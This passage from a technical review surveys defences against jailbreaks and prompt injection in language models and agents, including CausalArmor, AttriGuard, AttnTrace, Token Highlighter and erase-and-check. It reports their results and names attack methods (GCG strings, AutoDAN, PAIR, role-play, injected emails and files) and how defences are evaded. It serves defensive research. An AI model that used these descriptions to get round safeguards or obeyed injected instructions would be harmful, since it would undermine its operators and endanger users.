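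*That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) suggests why such patterns are informative. Its detector records how each word changes the classifier's raw scores and sorts these changes by size, so its input is the sorted changes and not the words themselves. A SHAP analysis found that the first few entries in the list influenced the detector most, which the paper attributes to the fact that replacing two or three words is usually enough to fool a classifier. *TextShield* (2023) added a second stage that uses the word scores to turn a detected sentence back into a harmless one.

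These attacks suit the concentration assumption unusually well, because an attacker who has to preserve the meaning of a review can change only a few words, and the attack depends entirely on them. Someone writing a jailbreak prompt can write several paragraphs from scratch, so the effect may be spread over many more words.

### A small model's attention to the system prompt

Companies often put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of each user's message. Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, start from the idea that a jailbreak succeeds by drawing the model's attention away from those instructions. Their detector works in four steps:

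1. It puts a short system prompt of safety instructions in front of the user's prompt and gives both to Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters.
2. Phi-2 generates one token. The detector reads how much attention each head in the last layer pays, from that token, to each token of the system prompt.
3. It rescales the weights within each head and joins them into one list. A system prompt of 20 tokens and a model with 32 heads give 640 numbers, however long the user's prompt is.
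4. A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, labels the list as an attack or as harmless.

The forest does not need to know which way a head pushes the model, because it learns from labelled examples which patterns accompany attacks.

Siska and Sankaran trained on 1,400 jailbreak prompts from a benchmark with 14 categories of attack, and on 4,500 harmless prompts that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia text. They tested on 269 jailbreaks collected from sources such as social media and forums, and on 2,000 ordinary factual questions. They also generated 577 new jailbreaks with ALMAS, a group of language-model agents. One agent proposes new strategies, starting from known categories, and another criticises the results until they improve. The critic tries to make the prompts more complex, not to get them past AttentionDefense, so this tests the defence on unfamiliar prompts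 but not against an attacker who adapts to it.

The baselines were random forests trained on embeddings of the prompt text, and GPT-4 used as a judge. Siska and Sankaran set every detector to a precision above 0.99, which means that more than 99% of the prompts it flags are attacks. They then compared F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where recall is another name for the true positive rate.

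| Detector | F1, known jailbreaks | F1, new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Forest on word frequencies | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Forest on Sentence Transformer embeddings | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Forest on OpenAI ada-2 embeddings | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| AttentionDefense with Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 with safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

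On known jailbreaks, the ada-2 embeddings did almost as well as attention. Attention's advantage appeared only on new jailbreaks, where it matched a version of GPT-4 that Siska and Sankaran say is 800 times the size of Phi-2. Still, an F1 of 0.86 at a precision of 0.99 means a recall of about 76%, so the detector missed roughly one jailbreak in four.

Catching 76% of the 269 known jailbreaks at that precision implies at most two false positives among the 2,000 harmless questions. But those questions, such as how old an actress is now, look nothing like jailbreaks. A request for a villain's monologue would be a harder test. Siska and Sankaran also compared candidate system prompts on the new jailbreaks themselves and reported the best one, which probably inflates the scores in the last column.

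The wording of the system prompt mattered a good deal. Some versions warned against harmful content, some against attempts to override instructions, and some against both. At high precision, the warnings about overriding were more useful. The choice of small model also mattered. Phi-3.5-mini, which is larger than Phi-2 and has had safety training, refused 41% of the new jailbreaks, compared with 8% for Phi-2. But its attention gave a much weaker signal, and Siska and Sankaran conclude that safety-trained models may be poor candidates for this kind of detector.

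AttentionDefense takes little compute, since Phi-2 runs on a single graphics processor and generates only one token. It accepts prompts of up to about 8,500 tokens. Any change to the system prompt requires regenerating the training data. Its explanation shows which of the defender's instructions Phi-2 attended to, but not which of the user's words were responsible, so a defence that deletes or weakens words could not use it.

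### Why an agreeable instruction helps detection

The detector in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* also adds text of its own, the agreeable instruction described earlier (for example, "You are a good Assistant"). It flags a prompt if the model is not confident enough about its first token. The detector itself uses no explainer. The researchers used one, based on gradients, to find out why the added instruction helps. They measured the instruction's share of the total score and corrected it for length:

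contribution = (scores of instruction tokens ÷ scores of all tokens) × √(all tokens ÷ instruction tokens).

In Vicuna-7B, the instruction contributed more to the first token for harmless prompts than for jailbreak prompts. The researchers infer that a jailbreak prompt draws attention away from the instruction and makes the start of the model's response less certain.

Prompt length could produce part of this difference, because the correction for it is incomplete. If every token had the same score, a five-token instruction would get a contribution of 0.45 in front of a 20-token question and 0.10 in front of a 495-token role-play prompt, so it would seem to matter less for the jailbreak.

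A test without the explainer gives better support. Vicuna-7B was usually more confident about its first token when given fluent jailbreak prompts evolved by the program AutoDAN than when given harmless prompts. Confidence alone therefore gave an AUROC of 0.16, much worse than guessing. Adding the instruction raised the AUROC to 0.79 on Vicuna-7B, and from 0.87 to 0.94 on Llama-2-7B. The instruction therefore affects the two kinds of prompt differently, though how strongly depends on the model. With a further adjustment to the model's probabilities, the full detector scored between 0.79 and 0.97 on handwritten jailbreaks across six models. It increased the time for a batch of harmless prompts from 394 to 396 seconds, while a rival that runs ten altered copies of each prompt took 1,568 seconds.

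### Leaving out the request and each document

Both detectors measure the influence of a trusted text that the defender has added to the input. With an agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools, the user's request already provides a trusted text. The agent also reads web pages, emails and files that other people wrote, and these may contain a prompt injection. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's emails, one of which tells the agent to forward the user's passport number. A defender can test whether the request or the email accounts for the agent's next action.

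*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) acts only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message, writing a file or running a program. It then removes the user's request and each tool result in turn, and scores each by the resulting drop in the action's log-probability, divided by the action's length in tokens.

The defence flags a tool result if

score(tool result) > score(user's request) − τ,

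where τ is a safety margin, set to zero by default. Suppose the agent proposes a bank transfer after reading an email. Its log-probability per token is −0.2 with all the texts, −0.3 without the user's request and −3.0 without the email. (These numbers are invented.) The request scores 0.1 and the email 2.8, so the defence flags the email.

Many commercial services do not return the probabilities this calculation needs, so a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, does the scoring in place of the agent. It processes all the shortened versions in one batch. In tests with Gemini-3-Pro as the agent, scoring models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

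After flagging a tool result, the defence has another language model remove any instructions from it and keep the facts. It then blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the flagged text, and the agent chooses its action again. Kim and colleagues show why the blanking is necessary with an example in which the agent read a file containing a landlord's notice about a rent increase. The file also contained a false message saying the agent had to pay to unlock the full text. Even after the defence had cleaned the file, the agent sent the money because its earlier reasoning had accepted the demand. Once the defence blanked out that reasoning, the agent went back to updating the rent. Across all the tests, blanking lowered the attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%.

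False alarms also do less harm with cleaning than with blocking. If a user asks an agent to pay an attached bill, only the bill contains the account number, so leaving out the bill could lower the payment's probability more than leaving out the request. The defence might then flag an honest bill, but the account number should remain after cleaning, so the payment can go ahead.

The main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates agents for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Kim and colleagues tried three styles of injection. The table gives the most successful style for each agent, with and without the defence.

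| Agent | Highest attack success | Tasks completed when not attacked | Time when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 1.30 times as long |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.0% → 0.5% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.27 times as long |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 8.9% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.22 times as long |

The two stronger agents lost six or seven points in usefulness, though Kim and colleagues describe the defended agents as nearly as useful as undefended ones. PromptArmor, a rival defence that cleans every tool result, reduced performance more, with Gemini-3-Pro completing 77.3% of tasks and taking 1.78 times as long.

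The paper also proves a bound on the risk. Suppose that, with the cleaned text left out, the log-probability of the action the user wants exceeds that of any malicious action by at least β. Suppose also that the cleaned text adds at least γ to this gap. Each malicious action then has a probability of at most exp(−(β + γ)). Adding up over *M* possible malicious actions and *T* steps gives

P(attack succeeds) ≤ T × M × exp(−(β + γ)).

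For 20 steps and 10 malicious actions, β + γ would have to be about 9.9 to lower the bound to 1%. Kim and colleagues did not estimate γ for every malicious action. The second condition also assumes that the defence found the injected text and cleaned it well, so the bound is of little use for injections that the defence misses.

### Rerunning the agent with weaker documents

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites documents instead of removing them. It keeps the facts but weakens any instructions in the text, then checks whether the agent would still take the same action.

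When the agent proposes a tool call, a second language model rewrites the latest tool results. It turns structured data, which can resemble a command, into ordinary sentences, and puts instructions into the third person, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also weakens claims that an action is necessary. The agent then chooses its next step again, using the same request and record of past actions but the rewritten results. The past actions stay fixed because two independent runs of the same agent diverge even without an attack.

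AttriGuard then compares the two choices. If the second run does not call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and returns a warning. If both runs use the same tool with the same details, the call goes ahead. If only the details differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's task. Requiring an exact match instead lowered the share of tasks completed from 70.6% to 64.7%. The agent continues its work from the original documents. When it worked from the rewritten ones instead, it completed 61.8% of tasks.

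AttriGuard was tested on AgentDojo with four styles of injection that took no account of the defence. On Gemini-2.5-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B, none of the 882 attack cases succeeded in any style, while the average success rates without a defence were 16.9% and 15.5%. Attackers who optimised their text against AttriGuard sometimes succeeded. When there was no attack, adding AttriGuard raised the share of tasks Gemini completed from 57.6% to 67.4% and lowered Llama's from 59.8% to 54.4%. CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's actions before it reads any documents, also stopped every attack, but Gemini completed only 38.0% of tasks with it.

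AttriGuard takes longer than CausalArmor because it runs the agent twice and rewrites each tool result. In tests under attack, the average time per task rose from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama. False alarms also accumulate on long tasks, because every legitimate call has to pass the test. Llama's completion rate fell by about 20% on travel tasks, some of which need 18 tool calls.

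The rewriting has to be fairly thorough. With only the structured data changed, 12.2% of attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeeded. Adding the third-person rewriting reduced this to zero.

### Tracing a bad output to its source

After an attack, someone may need to find the text that caused it. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) starts from a suspicious output, divides the model's input into passages of about 100 words, and ranks them by the attention from the output to each passage.

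Averaging the attention over every token in a passage has two faults. Attention concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, and the scores of the others are mostly noise. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. Attention also spreads out when several passages lead to the same output. If an attention head gives *m* tokens equal weight, each receives at most 1/*m* of its attention. AttnTrace reduces this effect by drawing 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, and averaging the scores. If an attacker has planted five copies of an instruction, a typical sample contains two.

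Wang and colleagues tested this by planting the same instruction five times in texts of about 11,000 words, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. Each method selected five passages. Precision is the share of selected passages that contained planted text, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method found.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of attention | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
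| Each passage tried on its own | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| Leaving one passage out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.55 | 455.9 |
| TracLLM, an earlier tracing method | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

Leaving out one passage probably did so badly because the other copies still produced the output. CausalArmor may have the same weakness if an attacker puts one instruction into two tool results. Each copy would score close to zero, and so would the user's request, since it does not call for the malicious action. The default comparison would then depend on tiny differences. A safety margin above zero would flag both copies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might spread an instruction over several texts, but argue that this is difficult because some passage usually has to give the decisive order.

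Trying each passage on its own was nearly as accurate as AttnTrace in this test and five times as fast. AttnTrace's advantage in accuracy was larger when attackers planted false information in a question-answering system's documents, with a precision of 0.95 against 0.77 on one dataset.

Removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest cut the success rates of six kinds of injection from between 57% and 86% to between 1% and 3%. AttnTrace can also trace outputs from closed models by using an open model's attention. When it used Llama-3.1-8B's attention, removing the top passages lowered the success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero. In one case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote a glowing review of a scientific paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to process 18,350 words and ranked the passage with that instruction first.

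A high rank does not mean that a passage is malicious, because an honest answer also has sources. Wang and colleagues therefore tried passing only the top three passages to an existing injection detector. On whole documents, the detector DataSentinel had flagged everything, including all the harmless texts. With only the top passages, its false positive rate fell to 6%, but it now missed up to 21% of the attacks. Since AttnTrace needs a finished output and takes about 20 seconds or more on long texts, it is better suited to investigating incidents than to checking every step an agent takes. (Wang and colleagues also report that it withstood an attack optimised against it.)

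### Why the comparison fails when the user is the attacker

CausalArmor and AttriGuard both rely on the user's request to show what the agent ought to do, but in a jailbreak the user's message is the attack. If there are no outside documents, CausalArmor lets the action proceed without scoring anything. If a defender scored the prompt anyway, removing it would make the harmful action much less likely. CausalArmor would take this as a sign that the user wanted the action, which is true in a jailbreak. AttriGuard would have no documents to rewrite, so its second run would receive the same input as the first and usually propose the same action.

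The defender of a chatbot needs a reference point other than the user's request, such as the developer's rules. AttentionDefense uses the system prompt and the "almost free" detector uses an added instruction, but both are much less specific than a user's request. A request to pay a bill makes one particular payment likely, while a rule against harmful content does not make any particular reply likely. Both detectors therefore need example prompts to measure how much influence the system prompt or added instruction normally has. The defender also cannot compare the harmful request with the role-play around it, because the same person wrote both and nothing marks where one ends and the other begins.

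The comparison can also fail when an honest user lets a document decide what the agent should do. If the user says "Complete the to-do list in this file", anyone who can edit the file can add a task, and the agent will have the user's permission to do it. He et al. consider such cases beyond what their method can settle. They excluded them from the AgentDojo tests, along with attacks that change only what the agent writes. Together, these exclusions removed 4 of 96 user tasks and 62 of 944 attack cases.

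## Weakening the flagged words inside the model

In a jailbreak, the harmful request and the words that stop the model from refusing it arrive in the same message. Token Highlighter (Hu et al., AAAI 2025) therefore works on the user's prompt itself. It scores every token, weakens the highest-scoring quarter inside the model, and lets the model answer the altered prompt. If the weakened tokens carried the jailbreak, the model should go back to refusing.

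### How Token Highlighter works

The explainer scores each token by the length of the affirmation loss's gradient with respect to that token. The defence then flags a share α of the tokens and keeps a fraction β, between 0 and 1, of each flagged token.

1. One forward and one backward pass score every token of the prompt.
2. The defence ranks the *n* tokens by gradient length and flags the top α × n.
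3. It multiplies the embedding of each flagged token by β and leaves the others alone:

x′ᵢ = β xᵢ if token *i* is flagged, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise.

4. The model writes its reply from the altered embeddings.

With α = 0.25 and β = 0.3, the backward pass on a 40-token prompt produces 40 scores, and the defence flags the 10 highest-scoring tokens. If a flagged token's embedding is (0.2, −0.5, …), it becomes (0.06, −0.15, …). The other 30 tokens keep their embeddings, and the prompt is still 40 tokens long.

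Hu and colleagues call this "soft removal". Setting β to 0 would be "hard removal", which they treat as equivalent to deleting the tokens, although a token with an embedding of zeros still takes up a position in the prompt. (The defence for image tokens by Zhang, Ma and colleagues in effect uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.)

Shrinking a token's embedding gives later layers more of the token's context and less of the word itself. Models of the Llama family, including Vicuna, rescale each token's vector to a standard size before each layer processes it, so shrinking doesn't change what the first layer's attention heads receive. But the model then adds the heads' output to the shrunken vector, so that output makes up a larger share of the sum.

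The defence also has no threshold for flagging a prompt as an attack. It weakens a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, including harmless ones, so it has no false positive rate in the usual sense. Any harm to ordinary users shows up as worse answers.

### Results on six attacks

Hu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and turned each into six jailbreak prompts, using GCG's optimised strings, the automatic rewriting programs AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, a handwritten role-play template called AIM, and many-shot prompts with 32 invented dialogues. The dialogues also contained optimised strings, so this attack was not a test of length alone. They ran the prompts on Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and used Llama Guard 2, a safety filter from Meta, to judge whether each reply was unsafe.

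The win rate measures the quality of ordinary answers. It is the share of the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark for which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows the results for Vicuna.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | Many-shot | AIM | Average attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.730 | 0.772 |
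| Token Highlighter | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.142 | 0.698 |
| Same weakening, random tokens | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.550 | 0.743 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.408 | 0.738 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.585 | 0.705 |
| Self Reminder | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.427 | 0.684 |
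| Semantic Smoothing | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.301 |

Token Highlighter cut average attack success from 0.730 to 0.142. Semantic Smoothing, which has the model answer many summarised copies of the prompt and combines the replies, did slightly better but ruined the quality of ordinary answers. Hu and colleagues name Gradient Cuff, their earlier detector, as the best rival that kept quality high. Their main text gives its average attack success as 0.243, but the full results in their appendix give 0.408, which is the correct average of the six rates. The higher figure widens Token Highlighter's lead on attack success, but Gradient Cuff kept a higher win rate.

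To test the explainer, the random baseline weakens the same number of tokens by the same amount but picks them at random. It reduced attack success to 0.550, so about 30% of Token Highlighter's improvement comes from disturbing the prompt, whichever tokens are weakened, and the rest comes from the explainer's ranking of tokens. Most of the random baseline's gain was on prompts with optimised strings, which are fragile. Chen reports that adding random noise to the embeddings of GCG prompts quickly made Vicuna refuse them, while it kept answering harmless prompts treated the same way.

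Against PAIR and TAP, the defence left attack success at more than half its original level. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that work on the prompt, may help explain the difference. It reports that such defences rely on the attack being statistically unusual text in a compact region, usually at the end of the prompt. It cites a finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) above 1,000. PAIR and TAP write fluent prose, and the perplexity filter, which stopped every GCG prompt, stopped none of theirs. But fluency cannot be the whole explanation, because AIM is also fluent and Token Highlighter stopped nearly all of it. The HARC experiments found that PAIR's rewrites can make the request itself register as less harmful, which may make them harder to stop.

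The Llama-2 results provide little evidence about the explainer. Without a defence, only 69 of the 600 jailbreak prompts succeeded. Token Highlighter reduced this to 11 and random weakening to 18. The win rate fell from 0.763 to 0.747 with Token Highlighter and rose to 0.775 with random weakening, so differences of about a percentage point are probably noise.

Hu and colleagues also tried attacks designed with the defence in mind, which raised attack success by at most about 0.1.

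### How sensitive it is to the settings

The results depend heavily on β. Each cell below gives Vicuna's average attack success, followed by its win rate.

| Share flagged | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 0.142, 0.698 | 0.463, 0.751 | 0.597, 0.772 |
| α = 0.50 | 0.080, 0.588 | 0.335, 0.733 | 0.545, 0.757 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.097, 0.464 | 0.210, 0.691 | 0.507, 0.756 |

With a quarter of the tokens flagged, raising β from 0.3 to 0.4 more than tripled attack success. AIM's success rate rose from 0.05 to 0.85, the same as with no defence. At β = 0.5, the setting Hu and colleagues chose for Llama-2, Vicuna lost no quality but most attacks worked. A defender would therefore have to tune β for each model rather than reuse a published value.

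Hu and colleagues say they chose their settings to balance attack success against the win rate. Their chosen setting scores exactly the same in this grid as in the main comparison, which suggests that they tuned the defence on the same prompts they used to report its results. Testing on new attacks would give a fairer estimate.

They also suggest that α and β may matter more than the choice of tokens for the quality of ordinary answers, because random weakening left the win rate almost unchanged. Their numbers only partly support this. With the same α and β, Vicuna's win rate fell 2.9 points under random weakening and 7.4 under Token Highlighter. Apparently, the tokens in a harmless prompt that most influence the model's agreement are also tokens it needs to answer well.

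The wording of the sentence of agreement, by contrast, made little difference. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with another agreeable sentence, and then with just "Here is", average attack success on Vicuna stayed between 0.142 and 0.145, so relying on one fixed sentence did no harm in this test.

### Adding a safety reminder

Self Reminder surrounds the user's prompt with instructions to answer responsibly. On Vicuna, it was weak against AutoDAN and AIM, which Token Highlighter handled best, but it was stronger than Token Highlighter against PAIR and TAP. Hu and colleagues combined the two defences, keeping α at 0.25.

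| Defence on Vicuna | Average attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self Reminder alone | 0.427 | 0.684 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.4 | 0.248 | 0.599 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| With Token Highlighter, β = 0.2 | 0.015 | 0.328 |

At β = 0.3, the combination reduced PAIR's success rate to 0.04 and TAP's to 0.06, compared with 0.27 and 0.38 for Token Highlighter alone, but the win rate fell from 0.698 to 0.536. Lowering β to 0.2 stopped almost no additional attacks and lowered the win rate by another 21 points, so there is little reason to go below 0.3.

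### Which words it flags

Hu and colleagues published the flagged tokens from six example prompts. In the three GCG prompts, every flagged token was in the added string. In the three TAP prompts, the flagged tokens included the words that set up a role, the instruction to write a report or a dialogue, and the instruction to begin the reply with agreement. These are plausible causes of a jailbreak, though six examples is a small sample.

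In harmless questions and in harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, the flagged tokens were mostly words such as "How", "What" and "Please", and punctuation such as question marks. So Token Highlighter flags the tokens that most affect the probability of agreement, whether or not they are harmful. In a plain question, these are often the ones that make it a question.

One exception is on the researchers' project page, hosted on Hugging Face, which shows a plain request for guidance on causing physical harm, with "guidance" and "harm" as the two flagged words. The missing sign matters here, because if "harm" pushes the model away from agreement, weakening it removes a reason to refuse. The published attack success rates cover only the six kinds of jailbreak, so they do not show whether the defence makes a model more likely to answer plain harmful requests.

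IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, a demonstration in a software toolkit, applies only the scoring step to a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. It scores a GCG prompt word by word, and the five highest-scoring items all come from the added string. "Physical" and "harm" have the lowest scores of all 23 items, but several words of the request score higher than parts of the string. The same string appears in Hu and colleagues' examples of attacks on Vicuna. The demonstration does not check whether it also jailbreaks Qwen, so the high scores may partly reflect how odd the text is.

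The same toolkit can score whole sentences. In a role-play prompt of three sentences, the one containing the request scored 0.32, and the two that set up the role scored 0.21 and 0.18. Weakening the highest-scoring sentence would make the request less clear but leave the role-play setup mostly intact. The model might answer a vaguer question instead of refusing. Llama Guard 2 labels replies only as safe or unsafe, so a harmless but confused reply would count as a success for the defence.

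### Computing cost

Scoring adds one forward and one backward pass to each request, regardless of the reply's length. In the same comparison, SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing each used 50 altered copies of the prompt, and Gradient Cuff used 50 queries. Hu and colleagues timed the defences on 25 ordinary questions and found that only Token Highlighter combined low attack success, a high win rate and a short running time.

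The backward pass also takes memory. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) estimates that Token Highlighter doubles the memory a model needs to answer a prompt. That estimate includes a gradient for every weight in the model, which the scoring does not use, so a careful implementation should need less. The need for white-box access is more restrictive in practice, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model through an ordinary text interface can neither compute the gradients nor alter the embeddings.

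### Tests on newer models

*Attention Slipping* tests the defence on four models newer than Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and Llama-2, which date from 2023, and suggests why it works. The study measures a model's attention to the harmful request just before it writes its first token, divided by its attention to the same request without any jailbreak text. As a GCG attack on Gemma-2-9B was optimised, the median of this ratio across attention heads fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. AutoDAN and many-shot attacks showed the same pattern. When the researchers applied Token Highlighter to GCG prompts and progressively lowered β, attention to the request recovered and attack success fell.

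This fits the idea that the defence works by drawing the model's attention back to the request. But β changed both quantities, so the experiment does not show that the recovered attention caused the refusals.

For the main comparison, the researchers collected only prompts that had already succeeded, so attack success without a defence was 1.00 by construction. A different judge, the HarmBench classifier, labelled the replies.

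| Model | Attack success with Token Highlighter | Win rate without it | Win rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0.76 | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 86.8% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 87.1% | 87.4% |
| Average | 0.48 | 83.2% | 82.9% |

About half of the attacks still worked, which looks much worse than the result on Vicuna. The difference is partly due to the settings. The researchers used β = 0.5 on all four models because, of the three values they tried, it came closest to matching the attack success of their own new defence, Attention Sharpening. A smaller β would have stopped more attacks and probably cost more quality. The test does show that the same setting protects some models far better than others. (Attention Sharpening, which concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens and needs no gradients, let through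 51% of the attacks, with an average win rate of 80.7%.)

Neither this study nor Chen's overview is independent evidence, because the three researchers who wrote *Token Highlighter* also wrote *Attention Slipping*, and Chen is one of them. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, proposes a rival defence that asks a model to grade each prompt from 0 to 9. It reports that Token Highlighter reduced average attack success on Llama-3-8B from 9.98% to 3.34%, a fall of two thirds, though nine in ten attacks already failed without it. It also reports a latency of 27.78 seconds for Token Highlighter. One extra forward and backward pass should take far less, so the figure may include the time taken to write the reply.

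These rates also come from different judges, and the choice of judge can change a result greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured attacks that use languages with little training data. The average success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching but 2.7% with a model as judge. They also sampled 100 replies to each harmful request, without any jailbreak, and half of the requests got a harmful answer, according to their model judge. Hu and colleagues' rates on Vicuna and Llama-2 appear to rest on one reply per prompt, so they may miss harmful answers that an attacker could get by sending the same prompt again.

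## Deleting or replacing the flagged words

Token Highlighter shrinks the embeddings of the flagged tokens, so the defender needs access to them. A defender can instead delete the flagged words from the text or replace them. A safety filter may then read the edited prompt and decide whether to reject the original, or the model may answer the edited prompt directly. With a filter, a harmless prompt reaches the model unchanged unless the filter raises a false alarm, whereas without one the model answers an edited version of every user's prompt.

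### Trying every deletion

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence that uses no explainer at all. Their method, erase-and-check, is aimed at attacks such as GCG, which leave a harmful request intact and add a string of tokens to it. When the string comes at the end, the defence works as follows:

1. It runs a safety filter on the whole prompt.
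2. It deletes the last token and runs the filter again, then deletes the last two, and so on up to a maximum of *d* tokens.
3. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose an attacker adds six tokens to a harmful request and *d* is 10. The sixth shortened version is the original request, with no trace of the attack. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the defence rejects the prompt, whatever the six tokens were. For a filter whose verdicts vary from run to run, the same reasoning gives

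Pr(erase-and-check flags P + a) ≥ Pr(filter flags P),

where *P* is the plain request and *a* is any added string of at most *d* tokens.

This is a strict guarantee, and the defender can calculate it without any attack prompts. The rate at which the filter catches plain harmful requests is a lower limit on how often the defence catches those requests with any string added, up to the maximum length. Kumar and colleagues built one filter by prompting Llama 2, which caught 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Another, a small DistilBERT classifier that they trained for the purpose, caught all 120 requests they had held back for testing. The guarantee depends on the rule that a single alarm is enough. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the shortened versions could cover strings of at most *d*/2 tokens.

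The cost depends on where the attacker may put the added tokens, because one of the deletions has to match them exactly. An AdvBench request averages about 16 tokens, so with 20 added tokens the prompt has 36. Setting *d* to 20 gives these numbers of shortened versions:

| Position of the added tokens | What the defence deletes | Versions to check |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | The last 1 to 20 tokens | 20 |
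| In one block anywhere | Every block of up to 20 tokens | 530 |
| Scattered | Every set of up to 20 tokens | About 55 billion |

DistilBERT can check every block of up to 30 tokens in 0.3 seconds on the short prompts that Kumar and colleagues used. For scattered tokens, the time rose from 0.32 seconds with at most two deletions to 4.59 seconds with four and 28.11 seconds with six, though they knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way. Long prompts are a problem even for single blocks, since a 400-token prompt has 60,100 blocks of up to 200 tokens.

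Checking many versions of a prompt also gives the filter more opportunities for error. If it flagged 1% of harmless texts at random, checking 21 versions of each harmless prompt would reject 19% of the prompts. Real errors are not fully independent, and Kumar and colleagues reduced them by also training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. DistilBERT then accepted about 98% of harmless prompts, even at a maximum of 30 deletions. Llama 2, which did not have this training, deteriorated faster as the number of versions grew. However, the harmless prompts came from ChatGPT and made simple requests, such as explaining how solar energy works, that any filter should accept.

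### Attacks outside the guarantee

The guarantee covers only prompts that contain a recognisable harmful request plus a limited number of extra tokens. A role-play prompt may contain no such request, so deleting its end leaves the scene and characters in place without exposing a plain harmful request. *Breaking the Assumptions* tested erase-and-check on 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from public sources, with six open models, deleting the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt. The average attack success rate was 13.16% at all three depths, compared with 13.33% without a defence, even though deleting half of a prompt removed 198 tokens on average.

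That explanation is convincing, but the audit's numbers should be read with caution. Three of the models refused every prompt when undefended but answered between 1% and 11% of them with erase-and-check in place. Erase-and-check only rejects prompts, so it cannot cause this. Either the models' replies varied between runs or the audit implemented the method differently. The audit also counts 91 successful attacks from prompts that the original rule would have rejected, because the audit labelled every shortened version of them unsafe.

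Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, found more benefit. Across nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, erase-and-check cut average attack success from 34.0% to 21.1%. Success fell from 40% to zero for requests hidden in a cipher and from 76% to 46% for AutoDAN, but rose from 22% to 28% for PAIR and from 40% to 44% for TAP. The rates for individual attacks are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts per attack, so these rises probably amount to two or three prompts. GCG, the attack the guarantee was designed for, never succeeded on this model even without a defence.

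Putting a plain safety reminder in the prompt reduced average attack success further, to 6.4%. Both defences made Llama refuse more of the harmless questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words. The refusal rate on these questions rose from 8.0% to 22.0% with the reminder and to 46.8% with erase-and-check. On Qwen3.5-4B, erase-and-check raised it only from 2.4% to 2.8%, so a defender cannot assume that the increase measured on one model will apply to another.

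### Letting scores choose the deletions

Kumar and colleagues also proposed faster versions without the guarantee. The simplest, RandEC, checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. Two others use word scores to choose what to delete, as later explanation-guided defences do. To test the faster versions, the researchers adapted GCG to evade the DistilBERT filter itself. Twelve added tokens were enough to reduce the filter's detection rate to zero.

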